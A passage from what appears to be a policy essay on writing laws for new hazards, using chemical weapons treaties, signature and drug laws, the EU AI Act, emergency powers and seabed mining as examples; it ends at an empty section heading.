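The technique rule is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can open the machine and look. The purpose rule requires evidence of what a person intends, and the effect rule may require an experiment that nobody should run. Inspectors could test for the required result by adding harmless sequences to the list and trying to print them.

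Broad rules can also cover too much. Flu viruses grow well in fertilised hens' eggs, so a literal reading of the effect rule might require egg farmers to hold a licence.

### The gas declaration of 1899

The law on chemical weapons has gone through several of these styles. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (*Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, International Committee of the Red Cross). This was an advance rule, since no army had yet used such a weapon on a large scale.

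The wording covered only projectiles, and only those with no other purpose, so a shell that also scattered shrapnel arguably fell outside it. At the same conference, the delegates wrote a broader rule, agreeing not to drop explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" (reprinted in Chest of Books' *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague*). That promise was limited to five years, which may have made the broad wording easier to accept.

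Germany tried gas weapons against French troops in October 1914 and against Russian troops the following January, with little effect. On 22 April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, its soldiers used no projectiles and instead released chlorine from storage cylinders, letting the wind carry it to the Allied trenches (1914-1918-online, *Gas Warfare*). The attack probably killed more than a thousand men.

Four weeks later a British MP asked whether any convention forbade asphyxiating gas released without a projectile. Harold Tennant, a junior war minister, replied that the declaration's terms covered only projectiles, although its purpose had obviously been to prevent the spread of gas (Hansard (1915), the record of debates in Parliament).

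Better wording might not have prevented the attack. The declaration's narrow wording gave Germany a legal argument, but the official *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas* (1915), issued that June, did not rely on it. The statement accused France of using gas first and quoted French instructions from February for grenades and cartridges that released irritating vapours. Both sides later fired gas shells in huge numbers, which the declaration had forbidden.

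The Geneva Protocol, signed in 1925, dropped the reference to projectiles and condemned the wartime use of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and any similar liquid, material or device. According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026), a study on The Trench, a website about chemical and biological weapons, this wording defined a chemical weapon as people then understood it.

The new wording covered both cylinders and shells, along with liquids such as mustard agent. But it banned only use in war, so states could keep making and storing the weapons. Many also reserved the right to retaliate with them. Because the wording was so broad, governments argued for decades about whether "other gases" included tear gas, which the United States used in Vietnam.

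### Banning chemicals by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans states from developing, producing, storing or using chemical weapons. Under a rule known as the general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the convention allows, such as industry, medicine or research.

Officials applying the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition first ask whether a chemical can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on living processes. If it can, they ask what the holder wants it for, then check whether the type and quantity fit that purpose. The ban covers any chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it appears on the convention's lists, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a guide from the Organisation for the Prohibition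 of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the convention.

The definition therefore combines an effect, a purpose and an amount. A waterworks may store chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but anyone who releases the same chlorine to harm people is using a chemical weapon, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains. The amount can show that a claimed purpose is false. A laboratory that tests gas masks might need a few grams of a nerve agent, but it would be unlikely to need ten tonnes.

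The negotiators wanted the definition to cover chemicals that nobody had yet made. In 2003 the convention's scientific advisers wrote that without such broad scope, new agents, "including those which are as yet undisclosed or undiscovered", would fall outside the treaty (quoted in Pearson, *The Importance of Implementation of the General Purpose Criterion*).

Novichok nerve agents tested the advisers' point. The Soviet Union had developed them during the Cold War, but they were missing from the convention's lists when somebody used one to try to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018. Dawn Sturgess later died after spraying herself with the poison from a discarded perfume bottle (Costanzi and Koblentz 2020, *Updating the CWC*). The convention's definition already covered possessing a poison in order to murder someone, so the ban applied without an amendment.

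### What the broad ban needs in practice

The absence of Novichoks from the schedules mattered more to the inspectors, who work mostly from these lists. The schedules determine which chemicals governments must declare and which factories the OPCW routinely inspects. In 2000, according to Pearson, the chemical weapons scholar Julian Perry Robinson observed that the OPCW's staff looked only at the 29 chemicals and 14 chemical families then listed. Governments must also report some large plants that make unlisted chemicals, such as those producing more than 200 tonnes of certain organic compounds, but these reports would not reveal a few kilograms of a new poison.

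The convention pairs a broad prohibition with a much narrower duty to report. The scientific advisers defended this division, writing that some unlisted chemicals will be dangerous wherever the line is drawn, and that inspection has to stay affordable and acceptable to governments. A legislature can copy this arrangement for other hazards, for example by forbidding anyone to make any agent in order to cause an epidemic, while requiring licences only for equipment that officials have listed.

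National authorities do most of the work of enforcing the broad prohibition, and they need a law under which they can prosecute. By July 2025, 166 of the convention's 193 member states had reported adopting one, and 130 had reported every basic measure the OPCW looks for, according to its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Only 139 had fully written into their laws a definition of the purposes the convention allows, which the general purpose criterion depends on. Some of the others may apply the treaty's definitions through a general clause in their law. The figures come from governments' own reports, and the OPCW attributes some inconsistencies in them to poor record-keeping.

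Lists also have to be updated. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed in November 2019 to add Novichoks to its strictest list, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, 82 states had the change in effect in their national law, 12 were amending their laws, and the remaining 99 had not finished or had not told the OPCW. Part of the difference comes from how national laws are drafted. Some countries copied the lists into their own statutes or regulations and have to amend them after each update, while others refer directly to the convention's lists, so an update can apply without a new law.

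Even the new entries have gaps. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published an article recommending that states list another family of Novichoks, because the poison apparently used on the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny belonged to that family and was still unlisted. If AI systems helped chemists design thousands of new toxic compounds, the ban would cover any that somebody intended to use as weapons, but the lists would fall much further behind.

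Pearson suggests using the regulators who already collect information about industrial chemicals to protect health and the environment. They know who makes each chemical and in what quantity, including chemicals on no weapons list. This is sensible because the convention's quantity test requires that information. But a regulator that looks for pollution will not usually check whether a customer's explanation for an order makes sense, so it would need a reason to report odd orders and somebody to report them to.

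### Utah's signature law

The chemical weapons lists are narrow parts of a broad rule. Utah tried a narrow rule without a broad one in 1995, when it passed one of the first laws on electronic signatures. Businesses wanted to know whether a court would enforce a contract that nobody had signed on paper. Legislators chose the most secure method they knew, public-key cryptography. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching one, which anybody can use to check that the secret key produced the signature. State-licensed companies called certification authorities would vouch that a key belonged to a particular person.

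The law gave signatures of the approved kind special legal standing. It did not ban other methods, but it left their status unclear. Few businesses used the system. Customers on the early web bought things by typing a password or a card number and clicking a button, and most never had a key of their own.

Later statutes defined a signature by its use instead. In 1999 a national body that drafts model laws for American states completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and Congress passed a federal law, E-SIGN, the next year. Under both, an electronic signature is any sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intention of signing. A typed name, a click or a fingerprint can qualify. E-SIGN also stops states from giving one technology a greater legal status than others. Utah adopted the uniform act in 2000 and repealed its 1995 law in 2006.

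The neutral statutes have lasted, but their drafters had the advantage of seeing what customers were already doing online. The statutes also left courts with the harder question of who had signed. Utah's approved method gave good evidence of that, but a typed name gives very little, so if someone denies having typed it, other evidence may be needed to prove them wrong. Vague wording also does much less harm in these statutes than it would in a criminal law, because they make transactions valid without punishing anyone.

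### A British drug law written by effect

Before 2016, British shops openly sold stimulants and imitations of cannabis as "legal highs". The main drug law lists banned substances, including some chemical families. Whenever the government added one, manufacturers could alter the molecule and sell the new version. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 closed this loophole by defining substances by their effect. It covers any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system.

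Alcohol, nicotine and caffeine also fit the definition of a psychoactive substance in the UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, so the Act exempts them, along with food, medicines and drugs that older law already controlled. Producing, importing or supplying a covered substance is a crime with a maximum sentence of seven years. Possessing one for personal use is legal except in places such as prisons.

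The government's scientific advisers had warned that it is hard to prove that a substance affects the mind without evidence from people who have taken it. Laboratories can test whether a compound acts on the relevant receptors in cells, but that is indirect evidence. It was also unclear whether the definition covered substances that affect the brain only indirectly. In 2016 the advisers concluded that "poppers", inhaled chemicals that widen blood vessels, fell outside the Act for this reason, and the government accepted their conclusion. Two years later the Court of Appeal held, in a case about nitrous oxide, that an indirect effect is enough.

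Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, is also a medical anaesthetic. Two prosecutions of people who sold it for recreation collapsed in 2017 after an expert witness accepted that it was a medicine and therefore exempt. The Court of Appeal ruled later that year that canisters sold for parties were not medicines. In 2023 the government banned recreational possession by naming nitrous oxide in the older law's list.

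The Act required an official review, which the Home Office published in November 2018. It found that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the substances, and that use had fallen among adults generally. But some sales had moved to street dealers, and imitations of cannabis were still seriously harming prisoners and homeless people.

The Act is hard to credit with all of the improvement, because the government also added a large group of these cannabis imitations to the older law in December 2016. The shop closures are the clearest result, since shops are easy to find. For street dealers, a substance's effect on the brain mattered less than whether the police were looking.

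### When the categories themselves are wrong

Britain's courts could settle whether laughing gas was a medicine without changing the structure of the law, but the first version of the EU's AI Act, published in April 2021, had a problem in its structure. Its drafters avoided naming particular kinds of software and sorted AI systems mainly by intended purpose, with heavier duties for purposes such as medical diagnosis or policing. A large language model, which produces text, has no single purpose. The model behind ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write a poem, produce computer code or help a doctor diagnose a patient, and the draft would have put these uses in different risk classes.

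Legislators added a separate chapter on general-purpose models to the EU AI Act, with duties that apply whatever the model is used for. This was fairly easy because they had not yet adopted the Act. If the draft had become law in 2021, the EU would have had to amend it.

The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel uses this episode to argue against neutral drafting in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025). He argues that AI gains unexpected abilities as it develops, so no legislature can write a text that stays suitable without change. In his view, broad wording can cover new versions of a familiar thing, but it is useless when the law's organising idea no longer fits the technology. No court could have interpreted "intended purpose" generously enough to classify a product with thousands of purposes.

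Schrepel also surveyed eight recent EU digital laws, including the AI Act, and found that their mechanisms for adapting were weak. He would keep principles such as liability and fundamental rights in the main statute and put technical thresholds in secondary rules that officials can change quickly.

Ojanen and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Koops and Greenberg, make the opposing case. A law that regulates the uses and effects of technology is not tied to a method that may soon be obsolete, and it does not favour one company's product over another's. One expert they surveyed argued that regulation states what a society values and that new technologies have to conform to it, rejecting the idea that law must always keep up with invention.

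The argument for basing rules on values is persuasive for some rules. A ban on deceiving customers does not need rewriting when a company starts to deceive them with AI. The argument is weaker for rules that have to sort products into classes before anyone uses them, as the AI Act does, because an official cannot tell from a value which class a product belongs in.

Experts in the survey gave neutral wording only moderate support. Of the 18 asked what would keep the AI Act relevant, 61% rated a technology-neutral definition as important, compared with 84% for giving enforcers enough resources. Some thought the Act's broad definitions would help it last, while another called the definitions ambiguous.

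Schrepel is right that stretching the words would not have rescued the 2021 draft, but a better draft may still have been possible. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a model that could already translate, summarise and write simple code, in June 2020, ten months before the draft appeared. Negotiators for the member states began proposing provisions on general-purpose systems in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The drafters had overlooked an existing technology, which is easier to fix than failing to foresee a future one.

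The chemical weapons treaty also shows that sorting by purpose can work. It classifies a chemical by what its holder intends to do with it whenever officials ask. The draft AI Act relied mostly on the purpose the maker assigned before sale. Like an AI developer, a chlorine maker can't know every buyer's plans, but the treaty doesn't depend on that knowledge. A draft that placed more duties on whoever put a model to a dangerous use would have handled ChatGPT better, but it would have made a small clinic responsible for a model it could not inspect.

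Schrepel's remedy of putting thresholds in secondary rules would have let officials change a number quickly, but the main statute would still have sorted by purpose. To protect against the failure of those categories, a legislature would have to let officials replace them, which would make it much harder for companies to know what the law will require.

### Testing a draft against past surprises

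A drafting committee can look for such mistakes before it adopts a text. It can take several past cases where a technology surprised legislators, work out an equivalent of each in its own field, and determine how its draft would apply. The surprises should differ in kind, and at least one should involve a harmless product that a broad rule caught by accident. The table applies this test to the effect rule on DNA, which requires a licence to sell "anything that lets an untrained person make a virus that spreads between people".

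| Past surprise | Equivalent for DNA | What the effect rule would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine from cylinders instead of shells | A kit of enzymes and tubes instead of a printer | Cover it, since the rule names no machine |
| Novichoks, which were on no list | A designed virus unlike any known one | Cover it, but no safe test may be able to show that the virus spreads |
| Language models with many purposes | A general laboratory robot that can also assemble DNA | Cover it, though the seller may not realise |
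| Embryo-like models made without fertilisation | An artificial germ that is not strictly a virus | Miss it |
| Laughing gas, which is also a medicine | Fertilised eggs, in which flu viruses grow | Possibly cover them by mistake |

The committee can close the gap for artificial germs by replacing "virus" with "anything that infects people and spreads between them". Excluding eggs is harder. Limiting the rule to products "designed to" let people make such a germ would exclude eggs, but it would also exclude the laboratory robot, which was designed for general use. The AI Act's first draft made the same mistake. A list of exempt products, like the one in the British drug law, would exclude eggs and still cover the robot, but people would argue over what belongs on the list.

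The committee should rerun the test after each change, because fixing the rule for one case can make it fail for another. The testers should be people who did not write the text. A committee that has just chosen the word "virus" will probably not think of germs that are not viruses, but a biologist or a manufacturer's lawyer who is paid to find a product that escapes the rule has good reason to look for them.

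The test would have helped in 1899, because inventors had been proposing for decades to release poisonous gas by means other than a shell. It would help less against a danger unlike any earlier surprise. For that, a legislature has to rely on somebody with the authority to extend or replace the rule after it passes.

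## Giving officials broad emergency powers or writing detailed rules

When a fire spreads through a town, officials may have to pull down undamaged houses to stop it. The Regulatory Transparency Project uses this example in *Checks, Balances, and Emergencies* to ask whether a legislature must first debate and vote, or whether an executive may act immediately and alone.

Broad emergency powers let officials act within hours against a dangerous invention that nobody foresaw. Under detailed rules, companies know what to expect and can contest a specific sentence in court, and an official with bad motives has less discretion. Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act is closer to detailed rules, since it would let a judge halt an AI model only for a few specified dangers.

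### When detail is worth writing

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the law professor Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers set the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", requires when it judges what somebody did. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time drivers, police and judges have to decide what is reasonable. People can also learn more easily what a rule requires, so they are more likely to follow it.

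Detail therefore pays when the situation recurs. Let W be the extra cost of writing the rule, s the saving each time somebody applies it, and n the number of cases. The rule is worth writing when:

n > W / s

Suppose a detailed law on one kind of toxic material costs $18 million more to write than a broad power, and saves $6 million per case in legal advice, disputes and delay. The law breaks even at three cases. If only one case occurs, the detailed law costs $12 million more overall than the broad power.

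Emergency powers do not quite fit this comparison, because officials issue their orders after the hazard appears but before they punish anyone. Companies can read the order instead of guessing how a judge will rule, which makes the advantage of a detailed law smaller. But officials write emergency orders in a hurry, and the comparison does not include the risk that they will misuse the power.

AI-accelerated science could produce many hazards in quick succession. Whether this favours detailed rules depends on how similar the hazards are. If twelve toxic materials appear in two years and one law covers them all, that law costs $18 million and saves $72 million. If the twelve hazards have nothing in common and each needs its own law, the laws cost $216 million and still save only $72 million. A team that needs eight months for each law would also finish only three of the twelve in those two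 years.

Whatever the hazard, a halt to sales needs a form of notice, a penalty for violations, a route of appeal and a rule on compensation. A legislature can write these provisions in detail once and reuse them for each hazard, while leaving open which products officials may halt.

### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers broad power to make emergency regulations, formally through the monarch. They must be satisfied that an emergency has occurred, is under way or is about to occur, that new measures are necessary to deal with it, and that the need for them is urgent. A senior minister may act alone if going through the monarch would cause serious delay.

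The Act defines an emergency by the harm it threatens. The definition covers any event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, and war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. The listed harms include death, illness, interrupted supplies, and contamination by biological, chemical or radioactive matter. An engineered pathogen, a drone attack and a leak of a toxic material would all qualify. A building material that causes cancer after thirty years is a harder case, because a minister would struggle to show an urgent need to act.

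Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. Ministers can use them to seize or destroy property, close off an area, ban an activity or suspend another law. The regulations may not conscript people, ban strikes, amend the Human Rights Act or create an offence that carries more than three months in prison. Ministers must declare that each measure is proportionate to the emergency. Courts can strike down regulations that breach human rights, because the Act treats them as secondary legislation.

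The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, or seven days after a minister presents them to Parliament if both Houses have not approved them by then. If Parliament is away, it must return within five days of the regulations being made. Ministers may make new regulations when the old ones expire, but Parliament must vote again on each new set. Under a narrower power in the Act, a minister can give listed public bodies urgent written directions, which end after 21 days.

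No government had made emergency regulations under the Act when Covid arrived. The UK Police Law Blog calls the power "draconian" and considers that the pandemic plainly met the Act's definition of an emergency. Ministers instead relied mainly on a public health law of 1984 and the Coronavirus Act 2020. Under the 1984 law, urgent regulations can stay in force for 28 days without a vote in Parliament, not counting long parliamentary breaks. England's first lockdown rules took effect on 26 March 2020, and the House of Commons approved them on 4 May.

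Strict checks on one power do little if ministers can get the same result through another with looser checks. A legislature that creates an emergency power for new technologies would therefore have to search its older health, chemical and customs laws for powers ministers could use instead.

### Two American statutes

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a US president act against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. After declaring a national emergency, the president may investigate, block, regulate or prohibit trade and other dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Presidents have used the act mostly for sanctions, such as blocking diamonds from a rebel regime in Sierra Leone.

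A president could probably use IEEPA to stop a foreign company from selling dangerous laboratory equipment to Americans. The law would not cover an American company that sold American equipment at home with no foreign party involved. It also exempts most published information, so it would do little to stop a foreign paper that described how to make a toxin.

An IEEPA emergency lasts a year, but the president can renew it any number of times without Congress's approval. Congress could originally end one by a vote of both chambers. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such votes have no legal force unless the president has a chance to veto them, and Congress changed the law to match. Congress now needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies remain in force, and the oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of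 1979.

In 2025 President Trump became the first president to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs, declaring emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits. In April he raised one of the tariffs on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and to 125% the next day. *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) says the tariffs were used in practice to pressure other countries over foreign policy. Companies sued, and lower courts ruled for them but left the tariffs in place during the appeals. Importers paid the tariffs for about a year before the Supreme Court ruled.

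The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make companies fill government orders ahead of others, direct scarce materials, pay for new factories and collect information from industry. Most of it expires unless Congress renews it, as it has many times. In 2020 President Trump used it to press General Motors to make ventilators. In 2023 President Biden cited it to require AI developers to report their largest training runs, which stretched a law about industrial supply to cover possible dangers from AI.

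The Defense Production Act could speed up the supply of masks or an antidote, but it would not let officials take a dangerous product off the market. Officials would need another law to do that, probably one that Congress wrote for an agency decades ago.

### How governments have used emergency powers

Governments quite often exceed their emergency powers. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, collected 853 declarations of emergency from around the world and classed 115, about one in seven, as unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did, and political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did. In a subset of 97 emergencies over domestic events, unlawful ones were more common where the constitution allowed emergencies on more grounds, which is a reason to be careful with a definition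 of emergency as wide as Britain's.

Emergencies were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber had to consent, but this does not show that requiring legislative approval is useless. A government that has to satisfy more requirements has more of them to break, and one that expects to lose a vote may skip it. A required vote at least makes it plain when a government has ignored it.

The pandemic reversed part of the pattern. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found in *Covid and the Constitution* that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies. The risk was also higher where emergency provisions were more permissive and, surprisingly, where the rule of law was better. Autocrats may have had less need to break the rules, because ordinary law already let them do what they wanted. Whatever the explanation, good courts did not reliably keep worried governments within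 their powers.

An earlier study of the pandemic's first wave, *This Time is Different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2022), found that many governments had used the virus as a pretext to restrict the media. Many also used ordinary executive decrees instead of declaring an emergency, much as British ministers chose the 1984 public health law over the 2004 emergency powers law.

It is also unclear whether broad powers save lives. Economists compared natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, allowing for how many people each disaster affected. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more special powers, especially the power to suspend rights. But the result was the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, and unused powers could hardly have caused deaths. Some other feature of those countries may explain both the constitutions and the deaths.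 The study is weak evidence that broad powers do harm, and it provides no evidence that they help.

All this research concerns nationwide emergencies, and most of it covers constitutional powers. A power to halt sales of one product would be less useful to a government that wants to silence journalists, so officials would probably abuse it less often, though they could still use it against a company they disliked.

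### What American courts now require

When American agencies face a new hazard, they usually look for authority in a broad phrase in an old statute. A 1944 law, for example, lets federal health officials make regulations to stop disease from spreading between states, and lists measures such as inspection and fumigation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used it to halt evictions across much of the country. In 2021 the Supreme Court blocked the order, which would have affected tens of billions of dollars in rent.

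The Court went further in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency could set limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction", but the Court held that this did not allow it to force the whole country away from coal. Under the Court's major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The same year, the Court blocked a vaccine rule covering 84 million workers that was based on a workplace safety law.

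*Loper Bright* (2024) affects smaller disputes too. For forty years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Court ended that practice, so judges now decide what the statute means themselves, though Congress can still expressly leave a decision to an agency. The EPA, for instance, treats some genetically engineered microbes as "chemical substances" under a 1976 law. If a company challenged that interpretation in a case about a new living material, the EPA could no longer win just by showing that it was reasonable.

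On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), that IEEPA, an emergency statute, does not authorise tariffs. The statute lets a president "regulate" imports, but the majority could find no law in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. They observed that when Congress allows tariffs, it names and limits them.

The six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues applied it and wrote that it has no exception for emergency statutes. Roberts quoted a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Justice Kagan and two others reached the same result by reading the text in the ordinary way. The three dissenters thought that the word "regulate" covered tariffs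 and that the doctrine should not apply to a law on foreign affairs.

The rulings leave an agency some room to act. A measure is fairly safe from being struck down if it resembles those the statute names, affects few companies, and follows the agency's past practice. A court could well uphold an order to recall one DNA printer under a product safety law, but it probably would not uphold an order under the 1944 health law to close every private biology laboratory, however frightening the new virus. An agency may not know whether its measure is lawful until a court rules, so its lawyers could advise delay.

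Congress can reduce this risk before a hazard appears by listing the measures it wants to allow, such as halting sales or ordering tests, and stating that they apply to products that do not yet exist.

### Designs between the two

A legislature can combine a broad description of the hazard with tight limits on the response. After losing the tariff case, President Trump turned to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows an import surcharge of up to 15% for up to 150 days. The Congressional Research Service doubts that the section covers trade deficits, and the government had earlier told a court that the section had no obvious application to them. Even if a president interprets the condition for using this power too broadly, the limits on the rate and the period still apply.

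| Power | What starts it | What officials may do | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Contingencies Act regulations | Ministers are satisfied that there is an emergency and an urgent need | Almost anything that Parliament could do | 30 days, or seven after presentation if Parliament does not approve |
| IEEPA | The president declares a threat from abroad | Listed actions on property with a foreign interest | A year, which the president can renew alone |
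| Section 122 | Serious problems with international payments | An import surcharge of up to 15% | 150 days, unless Congress extends it |

Judges can quickly apply a list of permitted measures, but officials may need a measure the list leaves out. The legislature could let officials add a measure that expires after seven days unless the legislature votes to keep it.

Court review needs a deadline too. The tariff case took a year, and 30-day British regulations might expire before a judge heard a company's challenge. Judges also need guidance on what to look for. Abiri and Guidi argue that courts reacted "incoherently and ineffectively" to Covid restrictions because they had no recent precedents, and call for constitutional tools designed for pandemics. For a sales ban, a statute could specify which facts the government has to prove and require a judge to hear objections within ten days.

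Powers can also widen with the level of severity that officials declare. A 2024 EU regulation on single-market emergencies has a vigilance mode, mainly for monitoring supplies, and an emergency mode with stronger measures. A similar system for dangerous technologies might let officials demand records and order tests when they suspect a hazard, stop sales for 30 days when they confirm one, and seize stock and close sites when it has already killed people. Officials would be tempted to declare a higher level than the evidence supports. Requiring published evidence for the middle level and a legislative vote within days for the highest would make that harder.

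### A dangerous method, day by day

Suppose researchers post online a cheap method for making a highly toxic powder. It needs one uncommon ingredient, which a dozen companies sell to battery makers and, in small amounts, to anyone who asks. The country has either an emergency power with the same time limits as the Civil Contingencies Act or a detailed law that requires sellers of 60 listed ingredients to check who their buyers are and report odd orders. Under that law, officials can add an ingredient after a public notice, 20 days for comments and a hearing.

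| Day | Under the broad power | Under the detailed law, if the ingredient is not listed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The method appears online | The method appears online |
| 1 | A chemist warns the government | A chemist warns the government |
| 2 | A laboratory confirms a key step without making the powder | A laboratory confirms a key step without making the powder |
| 3 | A minister bans sales to buyers without a permit and demands records of recent orders | Officials start drafting a notice |
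| 4 | The minister presents the regulations to Parliament | Sales continue |
| 5 | Police begin visiting unexplained buyers | Officials publish the notice |
| 7 | Last day for an absent Parliament to return | Sales continue, and buyers now know which ingredient matters |
| 10 | Regulations lapse tonight unless both Houses have approved them | A battery maker asks for an exemption |
| 26 | Permits are in routine use | Officials hold the hearing |
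| 32 | Last day of the regulations, unless a minister makes new ones | Officials finish their decision |
| 33 | Sales are free again if nobody has acted | Officials add the ingredient to the list |
| 40 | A second set of regulations may be in force | Sellers must start checking buyers |

The broad power stops open sales on day 3, and the detailed law stops them on day 40. If the ingredient had already been among the 60, however, the detailed law would have been faster than the broad power, because sellers would have been checking buyers before the method appeared. A seller could then have reported a strange order on day 1 without waiting for a minister.

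The two procedures also lead to different mistakes. On day 3 the minister might forget the battery makers, whose factories would stop until somebody arranged permits. Both Houses could correct this by approving the regulations with an amendment. Under the detailed law, a battery maker can object during the comment period and perhaps win an exemption before the rule takes effect.

The country would do best with both laws. A minister could ban open sales on day 3, and officials could publish the notice the same day without giving buyers a chance to stock up. Because the notice would come out two days earlier, sellers would start checking on day 38. The first ban ends on day 32, so the minister would still need to renew it once. The legislature could avoid the renewal by cutting five days from the listing procedure, but those days would have to come from the time for comments or preparation.

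The need to convert emergency bans into listings grows with the number of methods. If researchers published one such method a month and each remained dangerous, by the end of the year Parliament would have to renew twelve sets of regulations every 30 days. Ministers would probably bundle them together, and members would stop examining them. Under the detailed law, officials would list each ingredient once.

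Neither law can withdraw the paper from circulation. Regulations could require a website in the country to remove it, which would limit free expression somewhat, but copies would remain abroad. Both laws work by controlling the ingredient, so if the method needed only things that every supermarket sells, officials could do little more than watch for poisonings and stock an antidote.

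## Agreeing conditional rules between states

A minister can stop open sales of a dangerous ingredient at home, but buyers may still be able to order it from abroad. Preventing this requires an agreement between states, which usually takes longer to negotiate than a national law takes to pass. States may find it easier to agree before a technology exists, because no government yet knows whether its own companies or armies will gain from it.

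### Bargaining before anyone knows who will win

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a race between the United States and China to build superintelligent AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think each country would rather be sure of 20% of the world's power and resources than have a 20% chance of all of it. The two could therefore promise in advance that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to make that promise.

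Some simple algebra shows how much ignorance the bargain needs. Let u(s) be the value a government places on a share s of the gains, on a scale where nothing is worth 0 and everything is worth 1. Let p be the government's own estimate of its chance of winning everything. It prefers the treaty when:

u(s) > p

Suppose a government values half of the gains at 0.7, on a scale where winning all of them is 1 and getting none is 0. It will accept an equal split unless it thinks its chance of winning, p, is more than 70%, so even a government that believes it is slightly ahead can gain by signing. But if two rivals each put their chance at 75%, neither will sign, although at least one of them must be wrong. A government that signed when p was 50% will want to leave once p passes 70%. If leaving would lower its payoff by c on the same scale, for example through lost trade, it will stay until p exceeds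 0.7 + c.

Early talks have other weaknesses. Ministers have little reason to spend time on a product that nobody sells yet, and scientists cannot prove that it will do harm, so opponents can always ask for more research. Some governments may sign only because they never expect to have to comply. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that such promises are very hard to make credible, and hope that AI will help.

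They apply the idea to space. A country or company with a temporary lead could claim materials from asteroids and the Moon, and then permanently dominate everyone else. States could agree now on limits, from a shared norm to an outright ban on using such resources, and write them as "if... then" rules. The limits might take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy had grown to 1% of the size of Earth's.

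When the 1% trigger is reached depends heavily on what counts as the space economy. Estimates that include satellite television and navigation are roughly $600 billion a year, already about half of the trigger. An estimate that covered only what people mine or make away from Earth would be close to zero.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 contains a similar condition. Its parties agreed to set up an international regime for the Moon's resources when exploiting them was "about to become feasible". The United States, Russia and China never joined, and the agreement has fewer than twenty parties. Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, about eighteen months after it signed the Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles that accept the extraction of space resources.

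### Seabed mining: rules for an industry that did not arrive

Rock nodules containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on the floor of the deep Pacific. A British expedition found them in 1873, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–28 July 2023* (2023). In the 1970s companies tested ways of collecting the nodules, and many governments expected mining to begin soon.

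The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, completed in 1982, declared the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of humankind. It created the International Seabed Authority to license mining there and share the proceeds. The convention also limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land, and it could require companies to sell their technology to the Authority's own mining business.

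Nobody knew when seabed mining would start or how profitable it would be, but everyone could see which countries had the companies and the ships. The argument that states can agree on rules because they don't know who will gain therefore hardly applied. *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention*, a law journal article, recounts that President Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982 because of its seabed rules. Most other industrialised countries signed but held back from ratifying.

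Metal prices then fell short of investors' expectations, and the industry did not develop. In July 1990 the UN Secretary-General began informal talks to meet the industrialised countries' objections, according to the United Nations, and states adopted a new agreement on 28 July 1994. It removed the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology, and it prevails over the 1982 text where the two conflict. The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) requires the Authority to take account of "the prolonged delay in commercial deep seabed mining" when writing rules, and to expand its institutions only as needed.

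The original negotiations had taken nine years, and the rewriting took four. It helped that no company yet had a mine at stake. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never approved the convention, so the country is still not a member of the Authority.

### The two-year clause

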